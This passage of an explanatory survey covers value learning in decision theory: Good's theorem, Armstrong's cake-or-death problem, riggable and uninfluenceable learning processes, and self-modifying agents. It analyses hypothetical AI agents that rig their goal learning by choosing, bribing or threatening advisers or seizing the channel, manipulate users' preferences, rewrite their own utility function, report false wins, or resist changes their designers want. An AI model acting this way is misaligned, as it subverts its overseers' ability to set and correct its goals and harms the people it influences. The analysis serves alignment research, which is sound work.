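London and Mohseni also assume that the agent is unsure how reflection will turn out, in a technical sense that makes the chance of an exact tie between u₁ and u₂ zero. Their Theorem 11 then states that refining an action that is currently among the best always has a strictly positive expected value. After reflection the agent can choose the better version, whose utility is greater than the average of the two because they are unequal. By the principle, the action's present utility is only the expected value of that average. The no-tie assumption rules out a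 gain of zero, which Good's theorem allows because an answer may leave the agent's choice unchanged.

Reflection can also settle a conflict between two values without putting them on a common scale. Suppose a town council can't decide how to weigh parks against libraries. If it looks at the plans in more detail, it may find that a library inside the park is better on both counts than either original plan, so it no longer needs the weights. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the agent's uncertainty leaves room for such an option, though it isn't guaranteed.

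### How much the principle assumes

Part of the gain in Theorem 11 comes from control, since the arborist benefits from distinguishing the two ways to share only if she can influence which one happens. London and Mohseni accept this, and compare refinement to a financial option, which is valuable because its holder may choose whether to use it. In the cake-or-death example, the agent gains instead because asking the programmer helps it match its action to the correct goal, even though asking doesn't add any new actions.

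The principle also doesn't distinguish careful reflection from an arbitrary change of taste. Suppose a council values three new libraries at 1.5 and could build them in brick or timber. A drug would give the councillors a random liking for one material, so they would value brick libraries at 2 and timber ones at 1, or the reverse. The average is still 1.5, so the equation holds, and by the theorem's measure the drug is worth 0.5. The councillors would get the same numbers by studying which material suits the town. London and Mohseni intend refinement to mean spelling out commitments that the agent already has, which would exclude the drug, but this restriction appears only in their interpretation of the model.

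The theorem therefore assumes that the later utilities are the right measure of success. It gives an agent good reason to reflect only if the agent already trusts reflection to improve its values.

London and Mohseni argue that refining values differs from learning facts. An agent that learns a fact changes its probabilities for states of the world, while an agent that refines its values changes which versions of an action it distinguishes and how it values them. They support this with games, where learning facts can backfire. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they show that if one player refines an action, both can expect to do better at the best equilibrium of the new game. In bargaining over a single resource, they show that both sides can expect to gain if the resource turns out to have separate parts that the two sides value differently.

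These results hold only under certain conditions. The zero-sum result requires each player's revised payoffs to vary independently of the other's, and London and Mohseni acknowledge that chess and poker would remain zero-sum however finely the players described their moves. The results also don't clearly separate values from facts. The arborist and the baker could have reached the same agreement if a botanist had told them that the seeds will grow without the rind. In both cases, they gain by seeing a better way to divide the orange.

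### When free information is not worth having

Some agents have coherent-looking reasons to refuse free information, because they don't share one of Good's assumptions about how to choose.

Bradley and Steele describe an agent that doesn't assign exact probabilities to everything. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn was selected, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. Once it learns which urn was selected, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3.

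If the agent always picks the option with the best worst case, it will decline the bet after learning either answer and end up with 0. It would therefore give up almost 1 to avoid being told. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which such an agent is allowed, but never required, to refuse free information.

Aversion to risk can have a similar effect. Ahmed and Salow use a well-known puzzle, the Allais paradox, in which a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100 and the agent faces two separate choices:

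| Option | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice one: gamble | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Choice one: play safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Choice two: gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Choice two: play safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people gamble in choice one but play safe in choice two, where they can have a million dollars for certain. Suppose they can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, the gamble and the safe option pay the same within each choice. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so a consistent person must gamble in both or play safe in both. In at least one of the choices, they would therefore be willing to take the option they now reject once they knew, which gives them a reason not to find out. Someone with these preferences cannot be maximising expected utility, but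 some decision theorists consider the preferences rational.

Information can also mislead when the observer can't tell exactly what she has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on "even" and loses. She likewise loses by betting on "odd" whenever the hand points to an even number. She knows this in advance, so she shouldn't look before betting. Good's proof excludes this case by assuming that the possible answers don't overlap. Some philosophers deny that anyone could have such evidence without realising exactly what it was.

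Imperfect advice can harm an agent who would have done well without it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would pick unaided and puts a dollar in it. Someone then offers you a note that names the right box and is 90% reliable. You get the dollar if you ignore the note, but if you read it, you follow it and get the dollar only nine times in ten. Good's proof ignores the possibility that your unaided choice is already matched to the facts, as it is here.

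Evidential decision theory can also recommend against learning something. It values an action by the outcomes the action is evidence for, even those it doesn't cause. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails under this theory, because the decision to look may itself be evidence of a bad outcome. London and Mohseni's framework comes from the same theory, but they avoid the problem by assuming that deciding to reflect is not itself evidence about anything else.

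### Costs and other people

Deliberation takes time, and Good's theorem doesn't justify gathering free information forever. Skyrms points out that an agent that always had more free information available and always waited for it would never act. The agent has to compare whole plans, including when each plan stops gathering information.

London and Mohseni suggest a simple stopping rule, under which the agent keeps refining as long as it expects the next step to gain more than it costs. They prove that this rule is optimal if each step gains less than the one before. The two 70% advisers don't fit that pattern, because the first answer gains nothing by itself and the second gains something only if the first was "cake". If each question costs 0.02, an agent following the rule asks neither adviser. A better plan is to ask the first adviser, and to ask the second only if the first says "cake".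 This costs 0.03 on average and gains 0.11.

Other people may also react to what the agent learns, or to the fact that it is learning. Suppose an agent can choose between a joint venture worth 6 under either of its candidate goals and an alternative worth 8 under one and 0 under the other, or 4 on average. While the agent is uncertain of its goal, it prefers the venture, and its partner can rely on it to stay. If it learned its goal and the partner stayed, it would leave for the alternative half the time and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. But a partner who sees it learning may withdraw, because the agent is now only 50% likely to stay. That would leave the agent with only the alternative, and an expected 4 instead of 6. It would do better to learn in secret or to sign a contract first.

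### No separate appetite for goal information

Learning about its goals is useful to a well-built value learner only if it might lead to a better action. World-conditional scoring has no term that rewards certainty itself, so an adviser who can't change the agent's choice is worth nothing to it.

A reward for asking, which designers might add so that the agent keeps checking with them, can make it ask questions even when it will ignore the answers. If every question earned a bonus of 0.2, the cake-or-death agent would consult an adviser who is right 60% of the time, although the answer would not change its choice. If it could repeat the question without limit, it would keep asking and never do anything else.

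Without such a bonus, though, the agent will stop asking once it is confident enough. If it gives the cake candidate a probability of only 0.1, it expects a utility of 2.7 from killing at once and 2.8 from asking a perfect adviser. If asking lowers utility by 0.2, the agent kills three people without asking, even though it thinks there is a one in ten chance that killing is wrong.

A designer who wants the agent to ask in such cases should look at how the candidates score mistakes. In Armstrong's example, the cake candidate gives three deaths a score of 0, which makes them no worse than doing nothing. If it gave them −100 instead, and the credences stayed the same, killing at once would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 100 = −7.3, and baking at once would have 0.1. Asking would still have 2.8, before subtracting any utility lost by asking, so the agent would accept a loss of up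 to 2.7 to get the answer. *The Off-Switch Game (2016)* relies on the same motive in its model of a robot that keeps its off switch working because it is unsure what a person wants.

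## Choosing which goal to learn

World-conditional scoring removes the naive cake-or-death problem because the agent scores each action it takes after getting an answer by the credences it will have at that point. But if the agent's actions affect those credences, it can steer them towards whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated cake-or-death problem.

He changes one detail of the example. The agent is still at even odds and can still bake one cake or cause three deaths, but it has now worked out from earlier evidence that the programmer will answer "cake" if it asks. Its credences, though, move only when it hears the answer. If it doesn't ask, they stay at even odds. World-conditional scoring then gives:

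- Asking: the agent hears "cake", becomes certain that cake is correct and bakes one, which is worth 1
- Not asking: the agent causes three deaths, which is still worth 1.5

So the agent doesn't ask, and it kills three people. *Cake, or death!* attributes this to the rule that sets the agent's credences, which changes them when the programmer answers but not when the agent already knows what the answer would be.

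The same rule can also make an agent too eager to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 in expected utility to hear an answer it could already predict. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent might get the answer it wants. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask leading or ambiguous questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

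### Conservation of expected ethics

Beliefs about ordinary facts don't have this fault if the agent updates them correctly. Before the drone looks at the calendar, it expects to end up either 90% or 10% confident that the customer is at work, with equal chances. These average 50%, which is its confidence now. In general, if an observation will turn out to be either o or not o, then for any claim h

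P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o) = P(h)

An agent can expect to learn something, but it can't expect to be moved in a particular direction. If it could, it should have moved already. Armstrong notes that this is close to van Fraassen's reflection principle, and he asks for the same property in beliefs about goals. For every candidate u and every action a,

E[ P(C(u) | a) ] = P(C(u))

The left side is the credence the agent expects to have in u after doing a, and the right side is its credence now. Armstrong calls this property conservation of expected ethics. Probability theory guarantees it for credences about facts, but designers write the rule that connects evidence to goals, and they can easily write one without this property.

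An agent that obeys the condition can still learn a lot. Asking may move the probability of the cake candidate from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided that the agent considers both outcomes equally likely. In the second cake-or-death case, asking would certainly move the probability from 0.5 to 1, which the condition forbids. An agent that obeyed the condition would already be certain of cake, and would bake one cake whether it asked or not.

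Now suppose the agent is only fairly sure what the programmer will say, and let r be the probability that the answer is "cake". Asking is then worth r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3.

| Probability of hearing "cake" | Asking | Not asking, if the credence in cake stays at 0.5 | Not asking, if the credence in cake equals r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
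| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the agent's credence stays at 0.5, it refuses to ask when "cake" is more than 75% likely. If its credence follows its forecast, asking never scores lower than not asking, as in Good's theorem.

### "The moral value is the hard one"

Armstrong found that this condition isn't enough. He returns to the agent that can make three of one thing or one of the other, and that learns which is the easy one before it chooses. If each is equally likely to be the moral value, making three of the easy one has an expected value of 1.5. Suppose a reliable source would tell the agent, if asked, that "the moral value is the hard one". The agent would then make one of the hard thing, which is worth only 1, so it avoids asking. If it expected to hear that the moral value is the easy one, it would be eager to ask, because that answer would be worth 3.

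The condition doesn't catch this, because the example treats cake and death alike. Before the agent knows which is easy, the cake candidate has an expected credence of 0.5 whether it asks or not. The difference shows only when we separate the two cases:

| Which is easy | Credence in cake if the agent asks | Credence in cake if it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0 | 0.5 |
| Death | 1 | 0.5 |

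Each column averages 0.5, but asking changes the credence in both rows. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

If cake is easy to make, an agent that obeys this must give the cake candidate a credence of 0 even if it never asks the source. It will make the hard thing whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the source.

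Armstrong was unsure whether anyone could build such an agent. He suggested starting with rough probabilities and adjusting them until the equalities hold, but he didn't know whether this would work in general or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. He also suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful if h can be any fact. He then turned to an indifference method, which drops probabilities over candidates and compensates the agent for changes to its goal.

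### What counts as a world

Commenters on *Cake, or death!* offered a simpler solution, which one of them based on the richer definition of a world. Under this definition, a world includes what would happen under every strategy, not only what actually happens. If the agent knows that the programmer would say "cake", it can rule out every world in which he would say "death", whether or not it asks. The cake candidate has probability 1 in all the remaining worlds, so the problem disappears. The same definition handles the source who would say that the moral value is the hard one.

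Another commenter reached a similar result by having the agent, when it doesn't ask, use the credences it would expect to have after asking. He added that this helps less when there are several advisers, because it isn't clear whose answer should supply the credences. The richer definition of a world has the same problem. A world may specify that one adviser would say "cake" and another "death", but someone still has to decide which answer determines the correct goal. If the rule is to believe whoever the agent asks first, the agent can choose its goal by choosing its adviser.

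### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of choice in general, for an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. The paper's "reward functions" give a number to each complete history, so they are utility functions in the sense used here. A learning process is any rule that gives each candidate U a probability P(U | h) for every complete history h. Dewey's formula needs such a rule, and Armstrong and colleagues score policies as he does.

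They define two properties that a good learning process might have. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's credences about its goal come entirely from its beliefs about its environment. An environment m specifies how the agent's surroundings respond to whatever it does. For an uninfluenceable process, there must be fixed probabilities P(U | m) for which

P(U | h) = Σₘ P(U | m) × P(m | h)

The agent uses its history only to work out which environment it is in, and the environment determines how likely each candidate goal is to be correct. The 2017 post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* had defined this kind of learning in terms of the starting state, so all uncertainty about the goal came from uncertainty about the state of the world before the agent acted.

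The weaker property is a condition on averages. After any history, the agent's credences produce a mixture of the candidates. A process is unriggable if the expected mixture doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Writing p for the past and π for the policy, this means that

Σₕ P(h | p, π) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U ]

is the same for every π, whatever has happened so far. If it isn't, the process is riggable.

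Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If we substitute the first formula into the second, the result no longer depends on the policy, because the agent's expected later beliefs about its environment equal its current beliefs whatever it plans to do.

A process can have these properties and still be inaccurate. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes an AI that meets two guards, one honest and one a liar, and must find out whether people prefer cake or death. If its rule is to ask a random guard at once and believe him, it may well get the wrong answer, but it can't influence the answer. A rule to find the honest guard first, and believe him only once it is sure, sounds better but lets the AI influence the result. Suppose the AI is 99% sure which guard is honest, expects him to say "cake", and finds death easier to deliver. It can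 leave before it becomes certain, or force him to say "death" first.

### A child chooses a career

The main example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. The banker candidate gives 10 and the doctor candidate gives 1, because banking is the easier goal to satisfy. There are four possible environments, depending on what each parent would say. The same rule has different properties under three different priors, which are the child's starting beliefs about the parents:

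| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the correct career is a fact that the child discovers by asking either of them.

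If the child is certain that they disagree, it simply picks a career by picking a parent, and it picks the mother.

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child can't raise the odds of either career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because no fact about the environment determines which career is correct. Suppose such a fact existed, and consider the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain that banking is correct, whatever the father would have said, so banking must be correct in this environment. If the child asks the father instead, the same reasoning implies that medicine must be correct in this environment, which is a contradiction.

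### The chess player who wants to lose

The child gains nothing from an unriggable process, since both parents are worth 5.5. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, though, an agent fully exploits an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win, and if it lands tails, the same holds for black. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals without swapping the sides.

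Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But if it swaps them, it will play white when it wants black to win, and black when it wants white to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals.

The condition on averages allows this for the same reason that it allows the statement about the hard value. The agent changes which goal goes with which side of the coin, but not how likely each goal is. Armstrong's stronger condition would forbid the swap because, given that the coin lands heads, the credence that white should win is 1 without the swap and 0 with it. If h can be a full description of how the environment would respond to anything the agent does, the stronger condition comes close to requiring that the process be uninfluenceable.

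### How far apart the two properties are

Theorem 4 of the paper states that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of environments. The counterpart gives the agent the same chances of every observation and the same expected mixture of candidates after every complete history, so the agent's optimal behaviour is the same under both.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with an example in which the child's career depends on a ghost, who is equally likely to want the child to be a banker or a doctor. Whichever parent the child asks, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, just as when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. But now the answer depends only on what the ghost wants, which the child can't change.

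The paper's construction keeps the four environments but changes the candidate utility functions. Where both parents would say "banker", the correct utility function is 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function. Where both would say "doctor", the weights are swapped, and where the parents would disagree, the correct function is half of each. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, so the child averages the function for two "banker" answers with the function for disagreement and gets exactly the banker function. However, neither parent suggested a goal that subtracts points for success as a doctor.

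The theorem also applies to the chess player. Suppose a ghost decides in advance which colour should win and controls the coin so that the agent always ends up with that goal. The goal is now a fixed fact, and the agent's choice to swap only determines which side it will play. It still swaps and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the goal may be one that nobody wanted the agent to have, even though the agent can't choose it.

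The two kinds of process respond differently to new information. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a case where the child finds a parent's diary before asking. If the mother's diary raises the probability that she will say "banker" to 0.8, while the probability for the father stays at 0.5, then asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and asking him is worth 5.5, so the child has a reason to prefer her. If it had found the ghost's diary instead, its forecasts for both parents would have changed together. The post concludes that a process can be unriggable but influenceable only if certain probabilities happen to coincide, and almost any extra information will make them differ. A designer who wants a process to remain unriggable as the agent learns more therefore needs it to be uninfluenceable.

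### Losing by every candidate's standard

Rigging can make an agent do worse by the standard of every goal it might end up with. Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", and both candidate goals subtract 1 for asking the mother. Under the banker goal, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. Under the doctor goal, asking the mother scores 0 and asking the father scores 1. Asking the father is better under both goals. But the child scores each choice by the goal it would have afterward, so it compares 9 for asking its mother and becoming a would-be banker with 1 for asking its father and becoming a would-be doctor, and it asks its mother.

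A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more troubling example. An AI can give a person heroin or ask her first. If it gives her heroin, it will see her ecstasy and then score giving at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, she will say no, and it will then score giving at −1 and asking at 1. Asking is better on either scale, but the AI scores each action by the values it would have afterwards, so it compares 5 with 1 and gives her the heroin. The commenter found it odd that the AI knows in advance how each action will change its mind but doesn't change it now.

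Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if there is another policy whose every possible outcome is better, according to every candidate utility function, than any outcome the first might lead to. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable learning process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its candidates would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another utility function in a way that preserves mixtures, so an even mix of two candidates becomes an even mix of their replacements.

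The proof constructs such a relabelling. Suppose actions a and b lead the agent to expect different goals. We replace the goal it expects after a with one that gives 1 to a and 2 to b, and the goal it expects after b with one that gives −1 to a and 0 to b. Both new goals score b one point higher than a. But the agent scores each action by the goal it would have after taking that action, so a gets 1, b gets 0, and the agent chooses a.

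Not every riggable process leads to such behaviour with the candidates it actually has. Without the penalty, the child who asks its mother loses nothing by either candidate. But designers who know only that a process is riggable can't rule out the sacrifice without examining the candidates' actual numbers.

### What someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the utility function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the contents itself. Their method instead has the agent maximise the function that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that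 message isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

In the formal version, the designers choose a default policy d, which the agent doesn't have to follow. For each environment m, they take the histories that d would lead to there and average the original process's credences over them:

P(U | m) = Σₕ P(h | d, m) × P(U | h)

If the child's default policy is to ask its mother, the correct career is whatever she would say, whether or not the child asks her. The father's answer matters only as evidence about hers. A child who already knows she would say "banker" doesn't need to ask anyone.

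The designers could have chosen the father as the default, in which case medicine would be correct if he would say "doctor". The remedy stops the agent from choosing its adviser, but someone still has to choose, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either parent. The agent also needs a model of people good enough to estimate what they would have said in a situation that never happened.

Designers can instead make a process unriggable by adding an algebraic correction after each action, so that the expected mixture of goals stays the same. In the paper's example, one action sets the goal to R, and another picks R or R′ at random. If the first action is the default, the corrected process sometimes gives the agent 3/2 of R minus 1/2 of R′. The agent would then want to score low on R′, although neither original goal rewards that.

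### The experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a four-by-three grid. A simulated agent starts next to a pile of money and a stethoscope, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Under the candidate goal "banker", the money is worth 10, and under the candidate goal "doctor", the stethoscope is worth 1. Both goals subtract 0.1 per turn. An agent that asks neither parent continues to consider the two goals equally likely.

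The experimenters compared a standard agent, which believes the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say. Both agents learned through Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method. The experimenters repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up and judged the results by taking the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent learns to do | Standard agent's own score | Standard agent's score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
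|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either way equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker", both agents end up with the money, but the standard agent first walks to her for an answer it can already predict, because it can't count banking as certainly correct until it has heard her. The detour lowers its score by 0.4 under either candidate, so this is a small case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

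The case where both parents would say "doctor" repeats the sophisticated cake-or-death problem. If the standard agent asks either parent, its goal becomes the stethoscope, which is worth only 1. If it asks neither, it can take the money and count it as half of 10. The agent has then achieved nothing and used up a turn, judged by the answer the mother would have given.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the agent asks its father because he is closer. By the mother's standard, it averages 5.2 when the parents agree, which happens half the time, and scores −0.3 when they disagree, because it fetches the wrong object. Its overall average is therefore 2.45. The problem doesn't appear in the agent's own scoring, under which this policy does slightly better than the counterfactual agent's longer walk to the mother.

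These experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm will find the bad policies that the theory predicts, even though nobody programs it to manipulate anything. They don't show how often larger systems would find such policies. The experimenters chose the parents, the distances and the rule of belief so that each fault would appear, and the agent's environment had only 36 possible states.

### Harm without rigging

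A critical comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that an uninfluenceable learning process may still fail to protect the people who teach the agent. Suppose the process assigns probability 1, whatever happens, to the goal of making the human teacher smile. No action can change that probability, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes her smile. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property doesn't guarantee what its name suggests, and that designers need to model the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment. The objection to the name is fair, because the definition protects the link between evidence and goals but doesn't limit what the goals can be.

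Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* He argued that rigging comes from splitting an agent into an estimator that learns goals by a fixed rule and a planner that can exploit that rule. In an assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's fixed but unknown preferences, a single agent both learns and plans. The preferences don't depend on what the agent does, so its optimal policy must conserve expected evidence about them and can't rig the learning process.

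Armstrong replied that the agent still needs an assumption that connects what people do to what they want. If it assumes that people ask for what they like, it may predict that someone who takes heroin will ask for more, conclude that she likes heroin, and supply it. Under that assumption, the agent has found an efficient way to satisfy her, so it doesn't consider this rigging. Shah accepted that a wrong assumption could lead the agent to give people heroin, but denied that it would do so in order to trick its own estimator. The two disagree less than they seem to, because a fixed goal does prevent rigging by definition, but the designers must still describe correctly how human behaviour reveals that goal.

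### When people can change the goal later

Armstrong and colleagues admit in their conclusion that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People's decisions depend on what they see and hear, which an agent working among them affects. To make such a process unriggable, designers would have to define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

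The counterfactual remedy has a serious limitation, because it makes the goal harder to correct later. If the correct goal is what people would have said had nobody switched the agent on, it can't include anything they learned by watching the agent misbehave. Yet the ability to make later changes is a large part of why anyone wants a machine to learn its goals. Designers often correct a goal after finding that the agent scores highly in some easy way they never intended.

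"Riggable" also covers processes that differ greatly in how dangerous they are, from one that lets the agent shift a probability by a millionth to one that lets it write its own goal. The child who can choose between its parents gains 9 by rigging, so a penalty of more than 9 for asking the mother would stop it. Designers might accept a riggable process if manipulation always lowers the agent's score by more than it gains, but that is hard to guarantee when the agent keeps finding easier ways to influence people. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify, though they don't say how to measure "almost".

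More recent proposals still rely on goals that people can adjust. The 2025 post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a plan by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, in which a neural network computes the agent's reward from its interactions with its user and its surroundings. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps. Because the agent's own interactions feed into the reward, it may be able to influence what it is rewarded for, unless the designers prevent this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the worry to the people who set and enforce an agent's goals. If these people stand between the agent and its objective, it has an incentive to change them as it would any other part of its environment. The paper cites counterfactual evaluation as one of the design conditions that can remove this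 incentive.

People's preferences may also change while the machine is learning them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but after it changes him, he rates each later one at 100. If the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, influencing him is the best policy whenever there are more than two steps. Over three steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

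Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the AI's only acceptable option is to do nothing.

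## Rewriting one's own utility function

An agent that wants an easier goal and can edit its own program can write that goal in directly instead of finding a convenient adviser. Omohundro expected agents to refuse this option because they would judge the result by their current goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned his argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they studied.

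### Predicting later actions and scoring them

Suppose a chess program is considering an action that would change its own goal. To evaluate that action, it has to predict the moves it would make afterwards and score the resulting games. It can predict the moves with its present policy or the policy it would have by then, and it can score the games with its present utility function or the later one.

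At every step in Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent picks an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and the utility function it will have from the next step on, which can be the one it already has. In another version, it picks its next policy directly. The agent can make any change at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but a guarantee that covers such an agent also covers one with fewer opportunities to change itself. Ordinary trial-and-error learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a learning program follows one fixed rule for responding to everything it has seen.

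Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, a step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before it, and the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. In general, the highest total is 1/(1 − γ).

Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which give an action a at step t these values, in slightly simplified notation:

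- Hedonistic: V(a) = E_now[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]
- Ignorant: V(a) = E_now[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ]
- Realistic: V(a) = E_then[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ]

Here k runs over the present step and all later ones, and hₖ is the history up to the end of step k. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have just after step k. E_now is the expected value if the agent's present policy chooses every later action. E_then is the expected value if the agent chooses each later action using the policy it has at that step.

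| Agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy that predicts later actions | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy an easy goal |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists changes that its designers want |

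The hedonistic formula above uses the present policy, but Everitt and colleagues note that their result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later actions, because the agent still scores the future by whatever goal it will then have.

### The chess player that can edit its goal

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

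Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent averages 0.5 per step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care which moves it makes. Each of the three agents then expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it leaves its goal alone.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.4 |

The hedonistic chess player rewrites its goal. Theorem 14 of the paper generalises this result by showing that, for a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. No step can score more than 1, and the new function scores every step at 1, so no other plan can do better. This is an extreme form of the sophisticated cake-or-death problem, because the chess player can choose the easiest possible goal itself, whereas Armstrong's agent needed a programmer's answer to move it to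 an easier one.

The ignorant agent has no reason either to rewrite its goal or to avoid doing so. It scores games by its present goal, but it expects to keep playing as well as it does now, however it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove this in general (Theorem 15) by comparing two plans that make the same moves and differ only in the policy that the agent installs for later. The ignorant agent predicts later moves with its present policy, so it predicts the same games under both plans. The proof also assumes modification independence, which means that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about its surroundings depend on its self-modifications, so the same games get the same score. A Mars rover that planned this way might drive into a rock and damage its computer, because it would expect to drive just as well afterwards.

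The realistic agent leaves its goal alone because it foresees that its later self would otherwise stop pursuing it. According to Theorem 16, every policy a realistic agent adopts will be optimal by its original utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent is acting optimally now and considers installing a policy that would respond suboptimally to something it may observe next. Since that observation has some chance of occurring, the agent expects less utility from the new policy than from its original one, so choosing the new policy would not be optimal. Its next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

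The realistic agent can still modify itself. It may install a faster program that plays the same moves, or a policy that would play badly only in positions it will never reach. Designers therefore don't have to penalize self-modification in the utility function, which might also discourage useful upgrades. Everitt and colleagues concede that the agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the original utility function. The theorem's more informative result is that the agent can't drift away from that function through a series of changes.

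The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess player whose goal is to receive reward might still make the chess program report wins that never happened. The player's utility function would stay the same, but its inputs would be false.

### Earlier versions of the result

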